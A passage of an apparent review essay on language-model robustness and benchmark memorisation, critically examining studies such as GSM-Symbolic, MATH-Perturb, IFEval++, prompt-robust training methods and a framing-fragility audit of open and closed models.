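The largest drops in accuracy in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and 88 on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1%, and *GSM-Symbolic* reports a significant drop for every model tested.

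This drop is real, but a reader might reasonably suppose that the problem mentions the small kiwis because they shouldn't be counted. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, tested that explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the original set was never released, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new clauses, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each was irrelevant. Accuracy fell much as it had in 2024 when all the clauses were included, but when only the 117 judged irrelevant were used, it fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

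The sample may be too small to reveal a drop of a few points. A more serious weakness is that GPT-5.5 chose the clauses. Other models probably also ignore clauses that it recognises as irrelevant, so the audit may have removed the difficult cases along with the ambiguous ones. Human annotators should repeat the audit. Even so, the result undermines any use of the 2024 figures as evidence about current models.

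### Changes that break the solution method

A change to a problem may leave the solution method the same or require a new one. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made both kinds of change to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of American competition problems. Twelve doctoral students edited as little text as possible and made sure each answer changed. A second annotator checked every answer.

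In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbours can go in either order, so 20 of the 720 ordered choices qualify and the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

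| Model | Original | Same method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

All 18 models did worse when problems were altered to need a different method. The scores alone are weak evidence of memorisation, because the altered problems were deliberately made harder. The wrong answers are more informative. Huang and colleagues inspected only 20 errors from each of two models, and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude's (25%) to memorisation. In most of these, the model applied the original method without checking that it still worked. Claude also solved the table problem in 10 of 20 attempts, so it did not always follow the old solution.

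These models date from early 2025 or earlier. Current models are far stronger at mathematics, so the hard-set scores are a poor guide to how they would do.

The problems that keep the original method test memorisation better, because 164 of them came from MATH's training set, which developers can legitimately train on, and 115 came from its test set. The next table shows the accuracy drop for each group, with averages calculated from the published scores.

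| Model | Drop, training problems | Drop, test problems |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 25.0 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| o1-mini | 0.6 | −2.6 |
| Average of 18 models | 4.2 | 0.1 |

Almost the whole average drop in accuracy came from problems the models had probably trained on. Without MetaMath, the average drops are 3.0 points on those problems and 0.3 points on the others. If small changes to a problem were enough to lower accuracy, both groups should have suffered. The main reservation is that all the models answered the same problems, so if the edits happened to make the training problems a little harder, most models would show this pattern without having memorised anything.

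### Ten near-identical instructions

Changed instructions can also test recall. IFEval is a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, extended it to *IFEval++*, in which every prompt has nine close variants. A language model wrote these variants, three each of three kinds.

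| Kind | Example | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Write a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words | At least 400 words |
| Reworded | Write a blog-style article about sleep, at least 400 words long | At least 400 words |
| Extra requirement | The original, plus a blank line between paragraphs | At least 400 words |
| Changed requirement | Write a blog post about sleep with around 450 words | Around 450 words |

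Some requirements, such as an answer in a particular data format, have nothing to adjust, so the variant changes the task instead. GPT-5-mini was then given the scoring code and checked every variant. In a trial, it caught 2,997 of 3,000 prompts with deliberate errors, though accidental errors may be harder to spot.

The study's measure, reliable@k, gives a group of k prompts one point only if the model's responses to all of them pass:

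reliable@k = 1 if all k responses pass, and 0 otherwise

The benchmark score is the average over all 541 groups. It is a form of worst-case accuracy in which the least favourable prompt can differ between groups.

Dong and colleagues tested 20 proprietary and 26 open models, usually at temperature zero. The middle columns of the table combine each original question with its three variants of one kind.

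| Model | Original only | With rewordings | With extra requirements | With changed requirements | All ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

The headline figure of "up to 61.8%" is the relative drop for Qwen3-0.6B, whose score fell 35.8 percentage points, from 58.0 to 22.2. GPT-5 had the smallest relative drop, at 18.3%. Rankings also changed, with Gemma 3 27B moving from 17th among the open models on the original prompts to 7th on all ten.

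These drops don't show that the variants were harder or that the models had memorised the originals, because a worst-case score can fall just because more prompts are added. If GPT-5 passed 95.9% of each kind of prompt, it could pass all ten prompts in anywhere from 59% of groups, if no group had more than one failure, to 95.9%, if the failures were always in the same groups. Its actual score of 78.4% is within that range. Average accuracy on the variants would be a better test of memorisation.

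For four models, Dong and colleagues also ran each original prompt ten times at temperature 1 and counted how often all ten responses passed.

| Model | One run | Ten runs of the original | Ten different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |

For the three Qwen models, rerunning the original prompt produced more than half of the drop. The comparison isn't exact, because temperature 1 adds random variation that the main test avoided. For Llama, most of the drop came from the new prompts. In the table of variants, three rewordings lowered its score by 3.2 points, while three extra or changed requirements lowered it by about 12. Part of that larger loss probably reflects harder instructions, since "around 450 words" is stricter than "at least 400".

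In a pilot with Qwen3-8B, even changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many responses fail. The second limit is looser, so greater difficulty can't explain these failures, and they are better evidence of unstable behaviour.

IFEval++ also shows how an altered test can become contaminated. When Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on further variants of the IFEval prompts, excluding only exact copies of the test prompts, its score on all ten rose from 34.8% to above 45%. Training on general instruction data lowered the score slightly. A model could therefore do well on an altered benchmark because its developers trained it on similar alterations.

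### Comparing items from before and after the cutoff

A tester can separate memorisation from brittleness by making the same kind of alteration to two groups of items. One group appeared before the model's training cutoff and the other after it. The model may have memorised the older items, but not the newer ones. The drop on the newer items therefore measures the effect of the alteration itself:

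memorisation = drop on older items − drop on newer items

In this invented example, each group has 400 items.

| Items | Original | Altered | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 82% | 70% | 17% | 5% | 12 points |
| After the cutoff | 75% | 68% | 13% | 6% | 7 points |

Judging by the newer items, 7 of the 12 points would probably have been lost without memorisation, which leaves an estimated 5 points due to it. A tester with only the older items might attribute all 12 to memorisation. Comparing only the original scores, 82% and 75%, would also be misleading, because the newer items may be harder.

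The estimate of 5 points is still uncertain. For paired results, the standard error of a drop is:

√[(share lost + share gained − drop²) / number of items]

This gives 2.3 points for the older items and 2.2 for the newer ones. The standard error of the difference is √(2.3² + 2.2²), about 3.2 points, so an estimate of 5 could easily be due to chance. With 1,600 items in each group, the standard error would halve and the same estimate would be significant. Few benchmarks have that many new items, so this design will usually detect only heavy contamination.

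The comparison also assumes that the alteration would lower scores on both groups equally if the model had been trained on neither. A tester can check this with an older model whose training cutoff came before both groups appeared. If that model loses 9 points on the first group and 7 on the second, memorisation cannot explain the 2-point difference, and the estimate for the newer model falls from 5 points to 3.

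If the model has trained on some of the "new" items, or on close copies of them, the estimate will be too low. Comparing MATH's training and test problems has the same weakness, because the test set is also public.

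## Instruction tuning and training for robustness

The evidence does not show that instruction-tuned models consistently cope better with new wordings than their base models, even though the tuning data contains thousands of requests in many wordings. Developers can also train for robustness directly, by varying the prompts or by adding a penalty when the model's output changes with the wording. Varied prompts help, especially in small models, but the penalties have added little, and scores still depend heavily on the prompt.

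### Base and tuned models compared

Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, conclude that instruction-tuned models are more robust than base models. They tested 12 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They base this conclusion on an altered version of IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions described earlier. They changed the requirements in its prompts, for example from avoiding commas to avoiding semicolons, and scores fell by 2.85% on average.

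The paper gives no IFEval scores for individual models, and it partly argues from the tuned models' higher accuracy, which doesn't show that their accuracy fell less. At least one altered prompt also contradicts itself by asking for a response in all lowercase letters and then forbidding them, while the checking program accepts only capitals.

Their results on MMLU allow a direct comparison. The table shows accuracy on clean questions and the drop, in percentage points, when half the words in each question contain a typo.

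| Model | Base, clean | Base, drop | Tuned, clean | Tuned, drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.6 | 5.0 | 56.9 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 61.8 | 3.4 | 50.2 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 | 5.8 | 68.0 | 7.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.1 | 6.4 | 59.6 | 5.7 |

The tuned version lost less in two pairs and more in the other two. It also lost less in the same two pairs when Kodavali and Singh doubled or deleted letters. Where tuning seemed to help, the difference was under one point, and scores varied by about that much between random versions of the test (standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.0 points). The only large difference was in Gemma 7B, where the tuned version lost more, contrary to the paper's conclusion. Typos in half of the words would slow down human readers too, but both models in a pair faced the same noise, so the added difficulty can't explain a difference between them.

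Kodavali and Singh also call Gemma 2 2B resilient, partly because typos raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options. The base version scored 7.4% on clean questions and 22.2% when a tenth of the words had typos. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the clean score probably comes from a fault in the setup or in answer extraction.

Another test replaced the correct option with "None of these", which then became the correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU fell to 5.4% in the base version and 14.8% in the tuned one. The tuned model scored higher in three of the four pairs, but even Phi-4, the best of the 12 models, reached only 33.8%. When "None of these" replaced a wrong option, most models' accuracy rose. Both results would follow if models rarely choose "None of these", because ignoring a wrong option leaves fewer wrong answers to pick from.

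These tuned models went through whatever training their developers chose, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tuned four base models themselves on 122,806 examples. They tested each model before and after tuning, with clean instructions and with noisy ones that had words deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelt. The table shows the accuracy drop when every instruction was noisy. BBH is a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks.

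| Model | MMLU, before tuning | MMLU, after | BBH, before tuning | BBH, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.7 | 5.4 | 11.8 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0 | 5.1 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5.4 | 5.3 | 14.6 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.3 | 6.7 | 10.2 | 11.7 |

Instruction tuning barely changed the drop on MMLU. On BBH, it made two models more robust and two less robust. Part of every drop is reasonable, before and after tuning alike, because some of the edits remove information. Deleting a quarter of an instruction's words, for example, can delete the task itself.

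In 2023, Sun, Shaib and Wallace reported in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* that tuned models lose accuracy when an instruction is worded differently from those in their tuning data. This is compatible with the claim that tuning helps, because the finding compares a tuned model with itself on two sets of wordings. The model could do best on the wordings it saw in training and still beat its base model on every wording. Cox and colleagues' comparison of Llama 2 models is closer to a real contradiction. The chat version seemed more sensitive to paraphrases than the base version, although their formula may have exaggerated the difference.

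Whether instruction tuning appears to make a model more robust to reworded prompts can also depend on the measure. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) tested four base models before and after ordinary instruction tuning. Llama 3.2 1B initially averaged 5.1 out of 100, with a gap of 5.9 points between its best and worst prompts. After tuning, it averaged 47.9, with a gap of 41.9 points. The gap was small before tuning because the model scored poorly with every prompt. As a share of the average score, the gap fell from 116% to 87%. Tuning widened the gap in points for three of the four models but narrowed it as a share of the average for all four.

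### Training on corrupted answers

Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, studied robustness to bad training data. By "contamination" they mean corrupted training answers, not test items that leaked into the data. They fine-tuned 23 models, with 270 million to 4 billion parameters, on sets of 11,265 clean instructions in which 25% to 100% of the answers were corrupted. Each set used one of four kinds of corruption: answers spelt backwards, answers with their words in reverse order, answers to a different question, or answers that contradicted the request.

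After training with a quarter of the answers spelt backwards, average accuracy on 2,018 new questions fell to almost zero. With a quarter in reverse word order instead, it was about 45%. Neither base nor instruction-tuned models were consistently more accurate. In the backwards-spelling test, the base version of Llama 3.2 3B scored 47.0% and the instruction-tuned version 0.25%. For Gemma 3 4B, the base version scored 0.35% and the instruction-tuned version 2.03%.

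A high score here may not mean robustness, because the scoring program reversed each response before checking it, so a correct answer spelt backwards counted as correct. Llama's 47.0% therefore means the base model had learned to write correct answers backwards. A model that ignored the corrupted examples and answered normally would score near zero, because the program would reverse its correct answers.

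Scaria and colleagues also found that larger models learned to give contradictory answers more readily, which they call a "capability curse". Phi-4-mini, which started with the highest accuracy (96.6%), had the largest drop. It also had the most accuracy to lose, but a higher starting score would not explain why the larger models followed the false pattern more often.

The three lines of work use the same word for different properties.

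| Study | What changes | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Kodavali and Singh | Questions, answer options or requirements | When the model is tested |
| Sun and colleagues | Wording of the instruction | When the model is tested |
| Scaria and colleagues | Answers that the model learns from | During training |

A model could do well on any one of these and badly on the others. Only the work on instruction wording directly tests whether a tuned model responds similarly to equivalent requests.

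### Ways to train for robustness

Sadrieh and Štefánik compared training methods under the same conditions. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 8B on 48 datasets for tasks such as answering questions, summarising and judging sentiment. They then tested the models on 11 datasets for types of task that were not in the training data, such as inference and working out what a pronoun refers to.

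Each dataset has several prompt templates, between 5 and 15 for the test datasets. Suppose the model is told that someone's view of a cinema screen was blocked and must choose between two causes. With one template, it must pick the best option. With another, it must pick the more likely continuation of a sentence ending in "as a result of". A third presents the item as an exercise. These templates differ by much more than a colon or line break. Sadrieh and Štefánik checked the templates by hand and removed any that changed the type of task.

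Each training step adjusts the model's weights to make the correct answers to a batch of examples (256 in this study) more probable. The simplest way to train for robustness is to vary the templates, which can be distributed among batches in several ways.

| Schedule | Templates |
|---|---|
| Single template | One per dataset throughout, as in standard instruction tuning |
| All shuffled | All of them, mixed at random |
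| All in one batch | All of them, with every version of an example in the same batch |
| One at a time | All of them, but only one in any batch |

A model trained on only one template per task can learn to associate the task with that template's form, just as models can learn to associate sentence patterns with topics. Training on varied templates makes this shortcut less useful.

**Prompt perturbation consistency learning (PPCL)** adds a penalty for giving different outputs to equivalent prompts. The software adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, which in PPCL has three parts:

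loss = λ₁ × CE(original) + λ₂ × CE(reworded) + λ₃ × JSD

CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer's tokens. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's average token probabilities under the two wordings. The λ values weight each part, and Sadrieh and Štefánik set all three to 1.

Suppose the correct answer is a single token, "yes", and the model gives it a probability of 0.95 under the original wording and 0.85 under the reworded one. Using natural logarithms, the cross-entropy terms are 0.051 and 0.163 and the consistency term is 0.014, so the loss is about 0.23. If training raised the 0.85 to 0.95, the loss would fall by about 0.13, but only 0.014 of that would come from the consistency term. The cross-entropy terms already train the model to give the correct answer to both wordings. The consistency term couldn't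 replace them, because it would be zero for a model that gave the same wrong answer to both.

**Contrastive instruction tuning (CoIN)** works on the model's hidden states:

loss = CE + λ × contrastive loss

The contrastive loss falls when prompts with the same meaning have similar hidden states, and when prompts with similar wording but different meanings have dissimilar ones. For example, training with this loss should move the hidden state of "Which word means the same as 'cold'?" closer to that of a paraphrase and further from that of "Which word means the opposite of 'cold'?"

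### What the training achieved

Sadrieh and Štefánik mainly used Rouge-L, which measures how much of the word sequence in a generated answer matches the expected answer. For each test dataset, they recorded the average score over all templates and the scores of the best and worst templates. The table shows these scores averaged over the four models and converted to a scale of 0 to 100. The averages and gaps are calculated from the published results for each model.

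| Method | Average | Best template | Worst template | Gap | Gap as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single template | 56.7 | 68.2 | 36.3 | 31.9 | 56% |
| All shuffled | 59.9 | 68.7 | 41.5 | 27.2 | 45% |
| All in one batch | 59.6 | 68.0 | 44.1 | 23.9 | 40% |
| One at a time | 59.9 | 69.1 | 44.2 | 24.9 | 42% |
| PPCL | 59.0 | 68.4 | 40.8 | 27.6 | 47% |
| CoIN | 58.9 | 67.8 | 42.6 | 25.2 | 43% |

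Sadrieh and Štefánik report that a gap of 40–57% of performance remained with every method. Single-template training left the largest gap, while every method that used several templates left one of 40–47%. Varied templates therefore removed about a sixth to a quarter of the gap in points for most methods. Chance inflates all of these gaps, particularly on the three smallest test datasets, which have 56 to 104 items each.

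The special losses, PPCL and CoIN, did not beat the simple schedules. Training with one template per batch had the highest average with both the best and the worst template, and it tied for the highest overall average. PPCL and CoIN trained on fewer templates because they require templates that have the same expected answer. This restriction does not explain their results, because an all-shuffled run with nearly the same restriction did about as well as the full one.

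The averages hide large differences between models.

| Model | Worst template, single | Worst template, one at a time | Worst template, PPCL | Worst template, CoIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0 | 36.3 | 31.6 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 30.8 | 44.9 | 36.8 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.6 | 46.2 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 | 49.3 | 47.0 | 53.0 |

The two smallest models gained about 15 points with their worst templates when they trained on one template at a time. Because using several templates also adds training steps, Sadrieh and Štefánik trained the single-template versions of these models for five passes over the data instead of one. Their worst scores rose only to 24.2 and 35.4, so the extra steps explain little of Llama's gain and about a third of Qwen's.

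On Llama 3.1 8B, most methods lowered the worst score, and only CoIN raised it. CoIN also had the highest average on Qwen3 8B, but it beat the shuffled schedule by only half a point. Differences this small are uncertain because the result can depend on when training stops. With one template per batch, Llama 3.1 8B's validation score was 64.3 after 4,000 steps and 56.5 after 5,000.

With four worked examples in the prompt, the untuned Qwen3 8B averaged 66.0 and its worst score was 46.9, both better than with single-template training. For the other three models, examples alone did worse than any kind of tuning. The examples came from the test datasets and included the correct answers, which favoured this method. They also add to the cost of every request, while training is a one-time expense.

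Robustness training looked less effective when Sadrieh and Štefánik also scored models by which permitted answer they assigned the highest probability. By this measure, the gap averages about 26% of accuracy after single-template training and 26% to 29% after the other methods, so none of them narrowed it. Training on varied prompts may do more to help models write answers in the expected form than to make their choice between answers more consistent. In the prompt-format tests described earlier, Seleznyov and colleagues also found that written answers were less stable than option probabilities.

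Sadrieh and Štefánik consider this measure less informative because a model can keep preferring the same option while its written answers change. Average accuracy was also only 47% to 59%, compared with about 42% for guessing, which leaves less room for any method to make a difference. Rouge-L gives partial credit to wrong answers that share words with the right one, and templates for the same dataset do not all expect the same answer text, so some templates may produce higher scores for reasons unrelated to robustness.

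### Conflicting updates from different templates

Sadrieh and Štefánik attribute the differences between schedules to conflicting gradients. A gradient specifies the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss fastest. When one batch contains every template for an example, the software averages their gradients. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient is (2, 1) for one template and (2, −1) for another. The average is (2, 0), so the update changes only the first weight. The templates have a sign conflict on the second weight.

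Gradients from different templates had conflicting signs on 57% of the trainable weights in one Llama model and 64% in the other. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Averaging the gradients reduced their size by about 18% to 20%. Conflicts were most common in the earliest layers and fell by about 23 percentage points between the first and last layers of the larger model, which is consistent with early layers responding most to surface wording.

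The share of conflicting weights overstates how much the templates disagree, because a weight counts as conflicting if any two templates disagree about it. The share therefore grows with the number of templates. With five templates and random signs, 94% of the weights would have a conflict. Different examples in the same template would also produce some conflicts, but Sadrieh and Štefánik don't report how many. Their figures show that templates pull the weights in partly different directions, but not how much of this comes from the wording.

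The test scores fit the explanation only loosely. Putting all templates in one batch produced the smallest gap and nearly the same worst score as using one template at a time, although under this explanation it should suffer most from conflict. The shuffled schedule also mixes templates within batches, and its average score was the same as that of the one-at-a-time schedule. Separate batches do not remove the conflict, because the opposing updates are still applied to the same weights, one after another. That might help explain the swings in Llama 3.1 8B's validation score.

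### Why the special losses did not carry over to new tasks

PPCL did reduce the quantity it penalises. The next table shows how much the model's probabilities just before it starts to answer diverge between templates, on average. Familiar tasks are held-out examples from the training datasets, and new tasks are the test datasets. Lower values mean more consistent predictions.

| Model | Familiar tasks, single template | Familiar tasks, PPCL | New tasks, single template | New tasks, PPCL |
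|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.109 | 0.024 | 0.070 | 0.088 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.114 | 0.021 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.126 | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.145 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 0.069 |

PPCL cut the divergence by 60% to 80% on familiar tasks. On new tasks, it reduced the divergence by about a quarter in the two larger models but increased it in the two smaller ones. Most of the improvement on familiar tasks came from the varied templates rather than the penalty. In Llama 3.2 1B, training on one template at a time without the penalty reduced the divergence to 0.033, close to PPCL's 0.024.

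CoIN failed in a different way. Its training loss uses the hidden state at the end of the correct answer. Sadrieh and Štefánik measured how much more similar hidden states were for the same item in different templates than for different items. At the end of the answer, this difference was 0.74 to 0.79 with CoIN and at most 0.06 with any other method. At the end of the prompt, CoIN's advantage shrank to 0.03 or less in the Qwen models and disappeared in the Llama models. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, the difference was 0.21 with CoIN and 0.26 with one template at a time.

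During training, CoIN gives the model both the prompt and the correct answer, but the model has only the prompt when it answers a real question. Different wordings of a question share the same answer, so the model can reduce the loss by making its hidden state depend on the answer, without learning to recognise that the questions are equivalent.

These results do not rule out consistency or contrastive losses in general. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested one method of each kind, on models with at most 8 billion parameters and mostly on tasks with short answers. They used the settings from the original CoIN paper without tuning them, and tuned the weight of PPCL's penalty only on the two smallest models. Poor tuning could partly explain the disappointing scores, but it is less likely to explain the failure to generalise, since both losses changed the quantities they were meant to change.

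### Training on noisy instructions

Alajrami and colleagues tried to make models robust by adding noise to the instructions in the training data while keeping the correct responses. They reasoned that noise discourages a model from relying on exact phrases. They created versions of the data with noise in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions.

The gains were mostly small. When every test instruction was noisy, models trained entirely on noisy instructions scored 0.1 to 1.4 points higher on MMLU than models trained on clean ones, and 0 to 3.2 points higher on BBH. Qwen 2.5 7B gained the most but still scored below its base model. On noisy BBH prompts, the base model scored 54.9%, compared with 50.6% after tuning on clean instructions and 53.8% after tuning on noisy ones. Training on noisy instructions did not generally harm performance on clean prompts.

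Alajrami and colleagues also shuffled all the words in every training instruction. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3% on clean BBH prompts after this training and 60.9% after training on the original instructions, a difference close to the variation between runs. The researchers suggest that the model often infers the task from the accompanying input. If so, noisy training teaches it to cope with a damaged instruction when there are other clues, but may not help when the instruction is the only clue. The tests did not examine this directly, because the MMLU and BBH prompts included worked examples that also reveal the task.

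### Smaller edits and the Nemotron recipe

In their August 2025 tests of prompt formats, Seleznyov and colleagues also compared four remedies, including both fine-tuning and methods that leave the weights unchanged. According to Sadrieh and Štefánik, the comparison included PPCL and training on several prompts, but tested only local edits, such as changed separators. A remedy that makes a model ignore changed separators might not make it treat two wordings of a question alike, so success on one kind of edit would be weak evidence about the other.

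Another way to handle typos and changed words is to correct the prompt before answering it. Alajrami and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison by Agrawal and colleagues in which having the model repeatedly clean up the prompt worked better than combining several outputs or aligning internal representations. Correction gives the model better input but leaves it as sensitive to such changes as before.

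NVIDIA reports that it used varied prompts to train a released model. Its researchers Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) say in *NeMo Data Designer* that the accuracy of early Nemotron checkpoints differed by up to 15 percentage points when the same questions were phrased differently. To address this, they started with 50 combinations of a handwritten introduction and an answer format. A language model then wrote variants that differed in sentence type, tone, strictness, length, subject area and the order of the prompt's parts. Judges filtered the variants for quality and for whether the format instruction matched the pattern used to extract the answer.

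The developers attached the resulting prompts to existing training problems, with 25% in a standard wording and 75% in varied wordings. They used this method for Nemotron 3 Nano and report that results varied roughly half as much between prompts across tests of science, general knowledge, competition mathematics and programming.

That is a larger improvement than Sadrieh and Štefánik found, possibly for several reasons. Nemotron's training varied the introduction and answer format, which a model may learn to ignore more easily than a restructured question. The test prompts may also have resembled the training prompts, and PPCL's results show that this can make consistency look much better. Greco and colleagues don't compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained only on standard wordings, so other changes in training could have contributed. They also give no table of scores and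 don't define "variation". If they mean variance, halving it would lower the standard deviation between prompts by only about 29%.

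## Whether open-weight models are more fragile than closed ones

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, report that open-source models are 2.2 times as fragile as commercial ones when a question switches between positive and negative wording. But their open-source group contains only small models, and their commercial group includes large open-weight models, which did as well as the closed ones. So their results don't show that open weights make a model fragile.

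### An audit of 23 models

Elkins and Chun wrote 14 ethical dilemmas, two each from medicine, finance, business, education, science, war and law. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has worked at a business that would be easy to rob. The model reads the dilemma and one of four proposals, then agrees or disagrees.

| Framing | Proposal | Answer that counts as endorsing the robbery |
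|---|---|---|
| Should | They should rob the store to pay for the surgery. | Agree |
| Should not | They should not rob the store to pay for the surgery. | Disagree |
| Goal even if | They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store. | Agree |
| No goal if | They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store. | Disagree |

The last column is how Elkins and Chun normalise the answers, so that they can compare positive and negative framings. Each model answered every proposal 30 times, usually at a temperature of 0.7. Its fragility on a dilemma is:

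fragility = highest share of endorsements under any framing − lowest share

A model that always endorses the robbery, or always rejects it, scores 0 for fragility. A model equally likely to endorse or reject it under all four framings would score about 0.19 on average by chance. That is far too little to explain the results, and lowering the temperature to zero did not reduce fragility.

The eight small open models averaged 0.81, while the eight US commercial models and the seven Chinese ones both averaged 0.36. OLMo 3 7B scored highest, at 1.00, and Gemini 3 Flash scored lowest, at 0.00. Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed model, scored 0.71, the same as Llama 3.2 3B.

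Elkins and Chun count 39,975 valid decisions, but 23 models could have produced at most 38,640 (23 × 14 × 4 × 30). The total must include answers from three other models they excluded for malformed responses.

### Whether the four framings are equivalent

Elkins and Chun treat the framings as logically equivalent after normalising the answers, but a consistent person could fail this test. Someone who thinks the robbery would be excusable but not obligatory can disagree with both "should" and "should not". The scoring counts the first answer as rejecting the robbery and the second as endorsing it, which gives the maximum fragility of 1.

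The "no goal if" framing is harder to defend. To score 0, a model that rejects the robbery has to agree that the family should not save their daughter. Many people who oppose robbery would not agree with that. Elkins and Chun acknowledge that the framings may have different implications but maintain that their logical content is the same.

The table shows how often each group endorsed the action, averaged over all the dilemmas.

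| Framing | Small open models | Chinese models | US commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should | 29% | 31% | 25% |
| Should not | 80% | 27% | 40% |
| Goal even if | 46% | 34% | 34% |
| No goal if | 97% | 49% | 61% |

Endorsement was highest under "no goal if" in every group, as expected if that framing changes the question. In the first two rows, which are a fairer comparison, the small models' endorsements rose by 51 points when the proposal included "not", while the Chinese models' fell slightly.

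Elkins and Chun suggest that the small models overlook the word "not", but negation probably did affect some of their answers. A model that overlooked "not" would disagree with "should" and "should not" equally often, and the small models came close, disagreeing with 71% and 80% respectively. But they disagreed with 54% of the "goal even if" proposals and 97% of the "no goal if" ones.

A habit of answering "disagree" could instead explain much of the pattern. A model that always answered that way would score exactly 1.00, as OLMo 3 did. Such a habit would still be a serious fault in a model that gives advice, but it differs from misunderstanding negation. Adding a few negated proposals that anyone would accept, such as "They should not poison the well", would show whether a model can agree with a negative sentence.

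### Size, reasoning and age

The small open models have between 1 and 7 billion parameters. The Chinese "commercial" group consists of DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, Qwen and MiniMax models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes these families as open-weight. Large open-weight models therefore had the same average fragility as the closed US models. Regrouping the published scores by whether the weights are open gives averages of 0.58 for the 15 open-weight models and 0.35 for the eight closed ones, but the small models account for all of that gap.

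Elkins and Chun argue that model size can't explain the difference, because its correlation with fragility was only −0.26 (p = 0.36). Those figures imply a sample of about 15 models, which is too few to rule out a sizeable effect. Elkins and Chun instead attribute the difference to "alignment investment", the effort developers put into training models to behave well, but they did not measure it.

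The chart of results by subject also includes Qwen3 8B, which is not among the 23 models. It averages 0.78, compared with 0.50 for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Size doesn't fully explain the differences in fragility, since OLMo 3 was the largest of the small open models and also the most fragile.

The test also favours models that can reason before they answer. The prompt includes an instruction to think first, but the required output puts the decision before the reasoning. A model without a separate thinking mode therefore has to decide before it writes any reasoning. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 scored 0.23 and the non-reasoning version 0.48. For Kimi K2, the scores were 0.32 and 0.39.

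The groups also differ in age, since Llama 3.2 dates from 2024 and GPT-5.2 from December 2025. But age can't explain the score of OLMo 3, which came out only weeks before GPT-5.2.

Accuracy tests show no clear difference in fragility between open-weight and closed models. In Brittlebench, GPT-5 lost more points on average than five of the six open-weight models, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost the fewest. In Kostić and colleagues' synonym test, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 15% of its above-chance accuracy and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120b lost 16%. Developers of closed models rarely publish model sizes, so a fairer comparison would instead match models by release date, use of reasoning and accuracy on the original questions.

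### Missing chat templates

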